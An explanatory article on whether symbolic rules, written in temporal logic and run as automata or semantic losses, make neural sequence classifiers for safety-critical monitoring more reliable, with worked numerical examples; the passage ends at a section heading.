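# Whether symbolic background knowledge makes safety-critical sequence classifiers more reliable

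## What is a safety-critical sequence classifier, and what would make it reliable?

A sequence classifier is a program that takes a series of observations, such as video frames, sounds or sensor readings, and returns one verdict on the whole series. It is safety-critical when a wrong verdict can injure people or do serious damage. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on recordings labelled with the correct verdict. Some researchers add *background knowledge*, meaning rules about the domain that people write down and give to the learning system along with the data. They expect the combination, a *neuro-symbolic classifier*, to be more reliable than a network trained on data alone, and have begun to test this under controlled conditions.

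*Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example in which two devices, A and B, run side by side. Each is always in one of ten states, numbered 0 to 9. Each state has its own sound, which the classifier receives as a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time). The safety rule is that whenever A enters state 4, B must later enter state 7. For instance, state 4 could mean that pressure is building up in A, and state 7 that B's relief valve is open. The classifier receives the spectrograms without the state numbers and has to decide whether a recording complies with the rule.

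*Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could endanger life, or cause large economic loss or extensive environmental damage. Pacemakers and flight controls are familiar examples, but Knight also includes emergency telephone lines and the software engineers use to design buildings. The two-device monitor also qualifies if anyone leaves the machines running because of its output. European law has a related term, "safety component", which the *AI Act Documents* define partly by whether its failure endangers people or property. According to the European Parliament, the duties for high-risk AI of this kind start on 2 August 2028 where it is built into regulated products.

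Engineers in these fields require very low failure rates. Knight cites the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which had to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. Machine-learning experiments are much smaller. Lorello and colleagues tested their classifiers on 100 sequences per task, and a classifier with a true error rate of 3 percent would still get all 100 right about one time in twenty. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 test sequences without an error.

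### Symbols, constraints and the order of events

A *symbol* is a discrete label for something in the input, here "A is in state 4" or "B is in state 0". A *relational constraint* is a condition on the symbols present at one moment. Despite its name, it does not have to hold, and is simply true or false at each step. The two-device case needs only simple constraints, *p* for "A is in state 4" and *q* for "B is in state 7", but a constraint can also compare devices, for example "A and B are in different states".

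A *temporal rule* concerns the order or timing of events across the sequence. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Sequence Classification with Relational and Temporal Knowledge* (Lorello, Lippi and Melacci, 2025) gives the example of cameras that monitor automated vehicles on a site. The vehicles must always satisfy relational conditions on their movement, such as those that prevent collisions. At certain checkpoints, they must also have completed their tasks in a set order, which cannot be checked from a single frame.

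Research in this area usually writes temporal rules in LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for sequences that end. A trace records which conditions hold at each step. LTLf adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"). The symbols below follow *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013); other works, such as *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026), use letters.

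| Operator | Sign | Letter | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | ○φ | Xφ | there is a next step, and φ holds at it |
| Eventually | ◇φ | Fφ | φ holds at this step or at some later one |
| Always | □φ | Gφ | φ holds at this step and at every later one |
| Until | φ U ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that |

"Until" is the basic operator of the last three. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ". Some formulas change meaning when sequences are finite. "Next φ" is false at the last step whatever φ is, so *LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) includes a weak version that is true there. On an endless sequence, □◇φ ("always eventually φ") means that φ recurs forever, but on a finite one it means only that φ holds at the last step. An engineer who copies a formula from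 a textbook on endless sequences may therefore get a different rule.

The rule for the two devices is □(*p* → ◇*q*), which means that at every step, if A is in state 4, then B is in state 7 at that step or later. This differs slightly from the English sentence. The formula allows B's valve to open at the same moment A enters state 4; requiring a strictly later response takes □(*p* → ○◇*q*). The formula also applies whenever A is in state 4, not only when A enters it, so if A is still there after B has left state 7, B must return to state 7. The formula sets no deadline. One opening of the valve can answer several alarms, and B may enter state 7 unprompted. *Response Property Pattern*, a catalogue entry on rules of this shape, describes both as general features.

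Two five-step recordings show the rule at work.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted:** state of A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| State of B | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Automaton after the step | clear | pending | pending | clear | clear |
| **Rejected:** state of A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| State of B | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Automaton after the step | clear | pending | clear | pending | pending |

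In the accepted recording, A is in state 4 at steps 2 and 3, and B responds to both alarms by entering state 7 at step 4. In the rejected recording, B responds to the first alarm at step 3, but A returns to state 4 at step 4 and the recording ends without another response.

The "clear" and "pending" entries are the states of an *automaton*, a machine with a finite set of states that reads a sequence one step at a time and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in. (These states are separate from the ten states of the devices.) The automaton for this rule has only these two states. It starts in "clear" and moves to "pending" when A is in state 4 and B is not in state 7. It returns to "clear" as soon as B is in state 7. Otherwise it stays in its current state. It accepts the sequence if it ends in "clear".

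Software can convert any LTLf rule into an automaton of this kind, though often a much larger one. Some automata, however, have no equivalent LTLf rule. De Giacomo and Vardi show that no LTLf formula can check whether a sequence has an even number of steps, which an automaton can do. An automaton is useful for a classifier because it has to store little about the past. Here it only has to track whether an alarm is still open, however long the recording is.

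### From sound to verdict

The classifiers in this research mostly follow one design, which Lorello, Lippi and Melacci describe as a chain of four stages. The *perception module*, a neural network, turns each raw input into probabilities over symbols, for instance 90 percent that A is in state 4 and 10 percent that it is in state 9. The *constraint module* uses these probabilities to estimate which relational constraints hold at that step. The *temporal module* uses those estimates and the previous position in the automaton to update the position. After the last step, the classifier adds up the probabilities of all accepting states and outputs the sum. If "clear" ends up with probability 0.8, the classifier assigns compliance a probability of 80 percent.

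Either of the two middle modules can be a set of written rules or another neural network that learns the same job, so researchers can swap one for the other and compare. The written rules must handle probabilities, whereas ordinary logic has only true and false, and they must let the training signal pass through to the perception module.

The training labels can come from several stages of the classifier. *LTLZinc* generates artificial test sequences and labels every stage: the symbols, the truth of each constraint, the automaton's path and the verdict. Real recordings seldom have all these labels. Often only the final verdict is labelled, and the perception module must learn its symbols from that alone. This is called *distant supervision*.

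### What "reliable" can mean

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an international definition under which a reliable item does what its users require, without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The definition doesn't specify what users require. Users of a sequence classifier could require at least six different things, and a classifier can meet some of these requirements but not others. The counts below are invented and describe two classifiers for the two devices, each tested on 1,000 recordings, 50 of which break the rule. Classifier X is a neural network that produces its verdict and its symbols in parallel. Classifier Y uses the automaton to compute its verdict from its symbols.

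| Count | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts (of 1,000) | 955 | 900 |
| Breaches caught (of 50) | 10 | 45 |
| False alarms (of 950) | 5 | 95 |
| Verdict agrees with the rule, applied to the classifier's own symbols | 950 | 1,000 |
| Recordings with every symbol right | 940 | 300 |
| Verdicts given with 99 percent confidence | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts among these | 45 | 2 |
| Right verdicts after someone adds background noise | 940 | 620 |

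X has the higher *verdict accuracy*, 95.5 percent against 90 for Y. But a program that always answers "compliant" would score 95 percent, because breaches are rare. X misses 40 of the 50 breaches, while Y misses five but raises 90 more false alarms. Y is therefore the better monitor if one *missed hazard* does more harm than about two and a half false alarms, which is surely true for a pressure vessel. NIST recommends reporting both kinds of error as well as overall accuracy, and notes that some failures do more harm than others.

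*Obedience to the rules* is a separate property. Y has it by construction, but X sometimes outputs the verdict "compliant" together with a set of symbols that breaks the rule. Such inconsistency can be very common. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 constraints for driving videos, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and tested six leading video models of the time against them. More than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one constraint, although satisfying all 243 is a severe test. Better accuracy did not always mean fewer violations, since one model detected road events better than another but broke more constraints. Violation rates also vary widely between datasets. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reports violation ratios between 10 and 20 percent for an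 ordinary classifier on four datasets and practically none on seven others.

Following the rules does not by itself make a classifier accurate. In one experiment in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025), a repair step applied to a document classifier's finished outputs cut rule violations from 13.3 percent to zero but did not change accuracy. *NASP-T* (2025), on the classification of aviation safety reports, therefore measures violations separately from accuracy. If a rule requires every report tagged as an engine failure to also be tagged as an emergency landing, and the classifier omits the second tag from 10 of 100 such reports, the violation rate for that rule is 10 percent.

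Y's weak point is its *intermediate symbols*. It gets the verdict right in 900 recordings but every symbol right in only 300. Many of its mistakes don't affect the verdict under this rule, since confusing state 2 with state 3 changes neither *p* nor *q*. They would matter if someone added a rule about state 2, and they already make any explanation the classifier gives for its verdict unreliable. Some recent work, such as *Time to Reason* (2026), therefore scores image reading and sequence verdicts separately.

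*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 verdicts at 99 percent confidence, about ten should be wrong, but X gets 45 wrong. Calibration matters wherever a person takes over the doubtful cases, because an operator cannot identify them if the classifier is equally confident about everything. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) examines models that must decide whether to ask a human about a robot's failure. The models' confidence did not track their correctness from case to case. A single accuracy figure, measured externally beforehand, was a better basis for deciding whether to ask than the models' own judgment.

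The last row of the table concerns *stability* under changed or hostile inputs. Y's correct verdicts fall from 900 to 620 when the room gets noisy. Accidental noise and deliberate attacks need different measures, and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes three: how often a constraint holds on the test inputs, how often an attacker fails to find a nearby input that violates it, and how likely an ordinary user is to encounter a violation.

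### The case for rules, and the doubt

One argument for written rules is that training data cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Two devices with ten states each allow 100 joint readings per step and ten billion different five-step recordings. The automaton needs only two states to classify them all. A network that learns only from verdicts has to infer the same pattern from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and might learn one that is similar but wrong. Relational constraints also reduce the possibilities. The 243 constraints in *ROAD-R* allow about five million of the roughly 2.2 trillion combinations of its 41 labels.

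Knight argues that testing cannot verify systems that must almost never fail, so it is attractive to make some part of the classifier correct by design. An engineer can also inspect the steps behind a verdict that comes from symbols and an automaton. When Y raises an alarm, the engineer can look up when the automaton went to "pending" and play back the sound. There is some early evidence of a practical gain too. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) joins automata to neural perception and reports better generalization than purely neural systems on a real event-recognition task.

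The rules may not make the classifier more reliable, because they operate only on the perception module's output. Suppose the module mistakes A's state 4 for state 9. Then *p* is false, the automaton stays in "clear", and the classifier passes a dangerous recording even though it applies the rules correctly. A falsely detected state 7 in B has the same effect, because it closes an alarm that nobody answered. In the rejected recording above, one such error at step 5 would reverse the verdict. Training on verdicts may not correct these errors. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Its network can label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. The training labels will not correct this mistake until a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian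 is in the road.

The rules may also be flawed. Knight lists defective specifications among the causes of many serious failures. *ROAD-R* had to drop sensible constraints, such as one against moving towards and away at the same time, because errors in the human labels contradicted them.

An experiment can test both views. If the case for rules is right, a classifier with rules should need fewer recordings to match the verdict accuracy of a network with the same perception module but no rules, and it should detect more breaches. If the doubt is right, that advantage should shrink as perception gets worse, and some classifiers with highly accurate verdicts should turn out to be deriving them from the wrong symbols.

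## How can rules about a single moment be built into a neural classifier?

Developers can build a rule about a single moment into a neural classifier in three places. They can add a penalty for outputs that break the rule to the training loss (the number that training is designed to reduce). They can end the network with a layer that lets through only outputs that satisfy the rule. Or they can pass the network's probabilities to a reasoning program that computes what follows from them.

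The choice of method depends partly on whether events can break the rule. A traffic light cannot be red and green at once, so a network that outputs both has misread the image, and a penalty or an output layer that enforces the rule can help. But a driver can fail to stop for a pedestrian, and if the last layer of a safety monitor forced every output to comply with "cars stop for pedestrians", the monitor would never report a breach. Rules that can be broken need a reasoning program that works out whether they hold.

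### Turning a rule into a number

Most methods replace the rule with a formula that takes the network's probabilities and returns a number between 0 and 1. Manginas and colleagues give the example of a frame from a driving video. The network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the driver being tired, 0.3 to the road being blocked and 0.6 to the car going fast. The rule is ¬fast ∧ (blocked ∨ tired), meaning that the car is not going fast, and the road is blocked or the driver is tired.

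Under *probabilistic semantics*, the number is the probability that the rule holds. Three yes-or-no symbols have eight possible combinations, and the rule holds in three of them.

| Tired | Blocked | Fast | Probability of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 |
| no | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 |

The sum is 0.344. This method is called *weighted model counting*: a "model" is a case in which the rule holds, and its weight is its probability. For a rule φ and symbols with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

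P(φ) = Σ [ ∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over all cases that satisfy φ, i over the symbols that are true in the case, and j over those that are false. It treats the symbols as independent of each other once the network has processed the image.

*Fuzzy semantics* replaces each connective with arithmetic instead of working through the cases. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. There are several options for "and", each with a matching "or". The table shows three common pairs, all from d'Avila Garcez and Odense's *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), applied to the driving rule and to a longer, logically equivalent version, (¬fast ∧ blocked) ∨ (¬fast ∧ tired).

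| Semantics | a and b | a or b | Driving rule | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 0.344 | 0.402 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | by counting | by counting | 0.344 | 0.344 |

For the original rule, the product version gives 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.8 − 0.24) = 0.344, which is the true probability. The formula a × b gives the probability that two independent events both happen, and a + b − a × b gives the probability that at least one of them does. Each symbol occurs only once in the rule, so the formula combines only independent parts. In the longer version, "not fast" occurs twice, and the product formula treats the two occurrences as independent events, which raises the result to 0.402.

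Lorello and colleagues warn that the product version overestimates probabilities in general, but it can also underestimate them. If device A is in state 4 with probability 0.9 and in state 9 with probability 0.1, it is certainly in one of the two, but the product "or" gives 0.91. Weighted model counting also gives 0.91 if a programmer enters the ten states as ten separate yes-or-no symbols instead of one choice among ten. Gödel semantics gives both versions of the driving rule the same value, but it gives "tired or not tired", which is always true, only 0.8.

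Fuzzy formulas take less computation, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that they were made for vague concepts. A statement like "It's hot" can be true to a degree, whereas "A is in state 4" is either true or false, so the number attached to it should express how sure the network is. A fuzzy value of 0.4 doesn't do this reliably, and the system's operator shouldn't read it as a confidence level. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) explains that some fuzzy operators also provide a poor training signal.

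### Compiling the rule once

Each additional yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of cases, so there are soon too many to add up. Weighted model counting belongs to a class of counting problems, #P, for which no fast general method is known.

*Knowledge compilation* moves most of the work into one step before training. Software rewrites the rule as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with two special properties. The inputs of an "or" gate can never be true together, so their probabilities add up. The inputs of an "and" gate have no symbols in common, so their probabilities multiply. One such form of the driving rule is

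¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ (¬tired ∧ blocked)).

Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.344, without listing every case. The classifier can reuse the circuit for every frame, and each use takes time proportional to the circuit's size. A second pass in the opposite direction gives the gradients required for training, which measure how much the result would change with each input probability. However, some rules take too long to compile or produce a circuit too large to use.

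### A penalty during training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed a penalty based on this probability:

semantic loss = −log P(φ), up to a constant factor.

The semantic loss takes the rule and the network's probabilities and returns a single number. Developers multiply it by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss, which measures errors against the labels. The semantic loss is zero when the rule is certain to hold, and grows without limit as the rule's probability approaches zero. For the driving frame it is −ln 0.344, or about 1.07. If every frame had to satisfy the driving rule, the quickest way to reduce this loss would be to lower the probability of "fast". The semantic loss does not depend on whether the car is really going fast.

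Xu and colleagues prove that this loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a list of conditions they consider reasonable. One condition is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss, so two ways of writing the same rule must give the same loss. Fuzzy penalties fail this condition, sometimes badly. The team tried two fuzzy encodings of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. One had the value 1 for every network output, and the other always stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither could guide training.

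The semantic loss helped most when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the exactly-one-class rule raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. When all the training images were labelled, accuracy was 99.3 percent without the rule and 99.4 percent with it. A network that fits fully labelled data already satisfies the rule on that data, so the penalty is almost zero and changes little.

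The penalty applies only during training, so the network can still break the rule at test time. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path between two points on a 4×4 grid with some connections missing. The semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7 to 70 percent, which left 30 percent that were not paths. The share of completely correct answers rose from 5.6 to 28.5 percent.

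*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes a fuzzy alternative that can express rules about all objects of a kind, such as "every vehicle keeps its distance". A property like "keeps its distance" becomes a function, often a neural network, that maps an object's features to a truth value between 0 and 1. Software such as *LTNtorch* (2024) turns the whole rule into a chain of differentiable operations, using any of the three fuzzy semantics in the table above. Training then adjusts the networks to maximize the rule's truth value.

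The word "every" needs a formula too. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to business processes such as loan applications, gives the usual one. For truth values u₁ to uₙ it is

for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p),

where p is at least 1 and sets how strict "every" is. Suppose three vehicles have the value 1 and a fourth has 0.2. With p = 1 the rule's value is the plain average, 0.8. With p = 2 it is 0.6, and as p grows it approaches the worst value, 0.2. The averaging can hide rare violations. If one vehicle in a hundred breaks the rule completely and the others obey it perfectly, the formula with p = 2 still returns 0.9.

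### A layer that blocks forbidden outputs

An output layer stays in place after training. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built one that takes the network's internal features and the rule, and returns probabilities for complete sets of symbols. For an input x and a set of symbols y it computes

P(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x).

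Here q is the probability before the rule applies, and c is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q × c over all possible sets, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose again that every driving frame had to satisfy the rule. Z would be 0.344, and the probabilities of the three permitted cases, in the order of the first table, would rise to 0.65, 0.07 and 0.28. The probability of "fast" would fall from 0.6 to zero, and that of "tired" would rise to 0.93. If the car was in fact going fast, the layer has turned a correct reading into a wrong one. The layer guarantees that the output is consistent with the rule, whether or not the output is true. Engineers could record Z as a warning sign, since a low value means the layer has discarded most of the original probability.

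Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with the semantic loss on the grid task and on a harder task. In the harder task, a network receives a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft II and has to mark the route from corner to corner with the lowest total weight. The numbers are percentages of test examples, and "correct" means identical to the reference answer.

| | Grid: correct | Grid: valid path | Warcraft: correct | Warcraft: valid path |
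|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.6 | 7.0 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| With semantic loss | 28.5 | 75.2 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| With output layer | 37.6 | 100 | 78.2 | 100 |

The layer improved both correctness and consistency, but more than six in ten of its answers on the grid were valid but incorrect paths. The Warcraft errors were less serious because many of the wrong routes had a total weight close to the minimum.

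The layer relies on compiled circuits, so it handles large rules poorly. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a faster layer that handles the symbols one at a time, in an order the user chooses. For each symbol, the new layer works out which values the rule still allows, given the values already fixed. If the network's most probable value is among them, nothing changes. Otherwise, the new layer picks the most probable allowed value and shifts the probabilities just enough to make it the most probable overall. In one example, a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. The new layer changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. The method still has to compile the rule beforehand, and the computation this takes can grow exponentially with the number of symbols that constrain one another.

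On 30×30 Warcraft maps, all of CASPER's outputs were valid paths, compared with 6.4 percent for the network alone, but only 12.1 percent of CASPER's paths had the lowest total weight. A user who saw only the validity rate could therefore badly overestimate the system. The older exact methods, including the layer by Ahmed and colleagues, exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example.

Konathala and colleagues also tested whether the layer helps during training or when the network makes predictions. On the 12×12 maps, the network alone found the optimal path in 59.7 percent of cases, and the full method found it in 78.7 percent. Adding the layer to a trained network without retraining reached 78.3 percent. Training with the layer and then removing it gave 57.8 percent, slightly worse than never using it. The network had not learned the rule, and almost all of the benefit came from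 the layer correcting its outputs. Developers can therefore add such a layer to an existing classifier, but they lose the guarantee if they remove it.

### A reasoning program after the network

The third approach keeps the rules symbolic and computes what follows from them. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connects neural networks to ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. The programmer writes the rules, and the network supplies the probabilities of basic facts, such as "this image shows a 3". To answer a query, DeepProbLog finds the relevant rules and facts, turns them into a logical formula, compiles it and returns the probability that the query is true.

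DeepProbLog's main example is adding two handwritten digits, given as images, when the training label is only their sum. The program contains the definition of addition, so the probability that the sum is 8 is the total probability of the nine pairs of digits that add up to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. When the label is 8, training raises the probabilities of these pairs. One example cannot show which pair is right, but a consistent misreading of the digits would produce wrong sums in other examples. DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate than a network that classified the two images directly into the 19 possible sums. After a small change to the program, the system could also add three-digit numbers, using the same digit classifier without further training.

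DeepProbLog's rules can refer to objects in general. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that the semantic loss works only with propositional logic, in which a developer has to name every symbol in advance.

With exact counting, the program guarantees that the probability of the answer follows from the rules and the probabilities of the symbols, but not that the symbols are right. An engineer who checks the answer against the displayed symbols also needs to know that the two can look inconsistent. If "tired" and "blocked" each have a probability of 0.6, a display of the most likely value of each symbol will show both as true, but the probability of "tired and blocked" is only 0.36, so the program will rate it as more likely false.

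Exact counting also limits these programs. In the tests by Konathala and colleagues, DeepProbLog could learn to add two digits but ran out of time with 16. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) reduces the computation by approximation. Scallop is a language based on Datalog, which programmers use to query databases with if-then rules. It tracks *proofs*, sets of facts that are enough to establish a conclusion, and can keep only the k most probable.

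The driving rule has two proofs, "not fast" and "tired", with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and "not fast" and "blocked", with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only the more probable proof and returns 0.32 instead of 0.344, a small error that can matter more over a long sequence. It also leaves "blocked" out of the calculation, so this frame doesn't help train the network to recognise blocked roads. With k = 2, the result is exact. Scallop's default is k = 1, but Li and colleagues found that k = 3 is usually a good compromise between speed and learning.

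One demonstration of the Scallop language uses a small version of PacMan, in which a player has to reach a flag on a 5×5 grid without meeting an enemy. The Scallop system succeeded in 99.4 percent of tests after 50 training games, while a purely neural system reached 84.9 percent after 50,000. Good rules can greatly reduce the training needed, but the two systems had very different jobs. The Scallop program already contained the rules of movement and the search for a safe path, so its network only had to recognise what was in each cell. The neural system had to learn all of this from images and rewards.

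### When should added knowledge help at all?

In all these experiments the researchers chose the rules and then measured the benefit. D'Avila Garcez and Odense ask when a benefit should be expected. They assume that the number of possible inputs is finite, which is true of any computer with limited precision. A trained network is then equivalent to a table that lists the labels for every possible input. Many tables fit the training examples, but only one is correct for all inputs. Training starts from random settings, so each table that fits has some probability of being the result. Background knowledge helps if it raises the probability that training produces the correct table.

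Their analysis needs two further assumptions. One is sufficient capacity: given enough time, training brings the network as close as desired to satisfying both the examples and the rules. The other, which they call Property 1, is that adding a rule has the same effect as crossing out all tables that break it and leaving the relative odds of the rest unchanged. It follows that

P(right table, with the rule) = P(right table, without it) / P(the result obeys the rule anyway).

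Suppose training without the rule finds the right table 10 percent of the time, and 40 percent of its results obey the rule. Adding the rule raises the chance of success to 0.10 / 0.40, or 25 percent. If all results already obeyed the rule, adding it would not help, which fits the tiny effect of the semantic loss on fully labelled digits. The formula also requires the rule to be true without exception, because a rule that is wrong for even one input excludes the right table.

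Many researchers think that neural networks favour simple solutions. D'Avila Garcez and Odense define a table's complexity as the length of its shortest description in logic, and assume that simpler tables are more probable. If so, the most useful rules to add are those that exclude simple wrong answers. For example, "accept if B ends in state 7" correctly classifies both recordings of the two devices in the previous section, and it is simpler than the real safety rule. A network could easily learn it, but the written rule would exclude it.

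D'Avila Garcez and Odense don't claim that real training has either property. They warn that a new rule, even a true one, can change the loss in complicated ways and make the right table harder to reach. Simplicity for a network may also differ from brevity in logic, because networks tend to give similar inputs the same label. The Warcraft results are another reason for caution. Under Property 1, the rule should have improved learning, but it improved the outputs while the network itself learned almost nothing from it.

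## How can rules about order and timing be built in?

In principle, a developer could apply the methods for single moments to a sequence by treating "tired at step 1" and "tired at step 2" as separate symbols and writing the temporal rule as one long formula. But three yes-or-no symbols over 30 steps become 90 symbols, with about 10²⁷ possible combinations. Knowledge compilation shortens the calculation, though often not by enough. When Manginas and colleagues timed DeepProbLog on a simple temporal rule, one training update on a single 15-step sequence took 140 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for their own method, NeSyA.

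NeSyA saves the time by running the rule's automaton, which summarises the past in a few states. Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza (2026) point out in *Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that a temporal rule can connect events any distance apart, and that a prediction that looks plausible at its own moment can break a condition set much earlier. Applying such a rule therefore requires some memory of the past. The automaton for the two devices read definite symbols, so it was always in one state. A perception module supplies only probabilities, so the classifier has to track how likely each state is.

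### Running an automaton on uncertain inputs

The example by Manginas and colleagues extends the driving frame from the previous section. If the driver is tired or the road is blocked at one step, the car must not be going fast at the next. The automaton has three states, here called "free", "caution" and "broken". Each cell in the table gives the condition for moving from the state on the left to the state at the top.

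| From | To free | To caution | To broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | ¬tired ∧ ¬blocked | tired ∨ blocked | never |
| Caution | ¬fast ∧ ¬tired ∧ ¬blocked | ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked) | fast |
| Broken | never | never | always |

The automaton starts in "free" and accepts the sequence if its final state is "free" or "caution". Because the conditions are logical formulas, this is a *symbolic automaton*. An ordinary automaton would need a separate transition for each of the eight combinations of symbols, and that number doubles with every added symbol. In each row, exactly one condition is true for any combination of symbols.

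Let αₜ(s) be the probability that the automaton is in state s after step t. At the start, α₀ is 1 for "free" and 0 for the other states. Each new observation then updates the probabilities:

αₜ₊₁(s) = Σ αₜ(r) × Tₜ₊₁(r, s),

where the sum runs over all states r. Tₜ₊₁(r, s) is the probability that the condition for moving from r to s holds at step t + 1, which weighted model counting computes from the perception module's output. These numbers form a *transition matrix*, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and the update multiplies the list of state probabilities by that matrix.

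In the first frame, the probabilities are 0.8 for "tired", 0.3 for "blocked" and 0.6 for "fast". In the second, they are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The two matrices are:

| From | Step 1: free | Caution | Broken | Step 2: free | Caution | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Caution | 0.056 | 0.344 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.3 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

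The condition for staying in "caution" is the driving rule from the previous section, so its probability in the first frame is again 0.344. Each row adds up to 1 because exactly one of its conditions holds.

The automaton starts in "free", so the first row of the first matrix gives the state probabilities after step 1: 0.14 for "free", 0.86 for "caution" and 0 for "broken". After step 2 they are

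- free: 0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.021 = 0.022
- caution: 0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.720
- broken: 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258

The acceptance probability is 0.022 + 0.720 = 0.742. This example is short enough to check by hand. The rule is broken only if a tired driver or a blocked road at step 1 (0.86) is followed by high speed at step 2 (0.3). This has probability 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, which leaves 1 − 0.258 = 0.742 for acceptance.

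Manginas and colleagues prove that the recursion gives the same result as listing every possible sequence of symbols and adding up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each state. The computation grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. The result is exact if the symbols at different steps are independent once the network has processed the images. A dirty camera lens that causes the same misreading in every frame would violate this assumption.

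### How the verdict trains the perception module

Training compares the acceptance probability with the label of the whole recording. The loss is −ln of the probability assigned to the correct verdict. If the two-step recording broke the rule, the loss is −ln 0.258, or about 1.35. The calculation from symbols to verdict uses only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the training software can trace how much each symbol's probability contributed to the error and adjust the network accordingly.

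In the example, the probability of a violation is

(1 − (1 − tired₁) × (1 − blocked₁)) × fast₂,

where the subscripts are the steps. Raising "fast" at step 2 by 0.01 raises this probability by 0.0086. The same change to "tired" at step 1 raises it by 0.0021, and to "blocked" at step 1 by 0.0006. Training therefore mostly pushes the network to see high speed in the second image. The other three readings get no training signal, because "fast" at step 1 and "tired" or "blocked" at step 2 cannot affect this verdict.

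The label does not show which reading was wrong. If the network had recognised the speed correctly but missed a tired driver, this update would still change the speed reading most. Only other recordings can correct that error, much as other sums correct misread digits in DeepProbLog. *DeepDFA* (2026) also combines known rules with an unknown perception function, and extends this approach to Moore machines, automata that attach an output to each state and so can return more than two verdicts.

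Some earlier work used temporal rules only as a penalty during training. Xie, Zhou and Soh (2021), in *Embedding Symbolic Temporal Knowledge into Deep Sequential Models*, trained a second network to turn both the automaton and a predicted sequence into lists of numbers, and used the distance between the two lists as an extra loss. This improved the recognition of actions and ingredients in cooking videos, with rules such as rinsing the cabbage before cooking it. However, Xie and colleagues extracted the rules from the complete dataset, so the rules may have carried information about the test videos. The second network is also less reliable than the automaton itself, which correctly decides whether a sequence satisfies a formula when its symbols are correct. The network was right in 83 percent of cases for simple formulas and 67 percent for complex ones.

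### The fuzzy automaton

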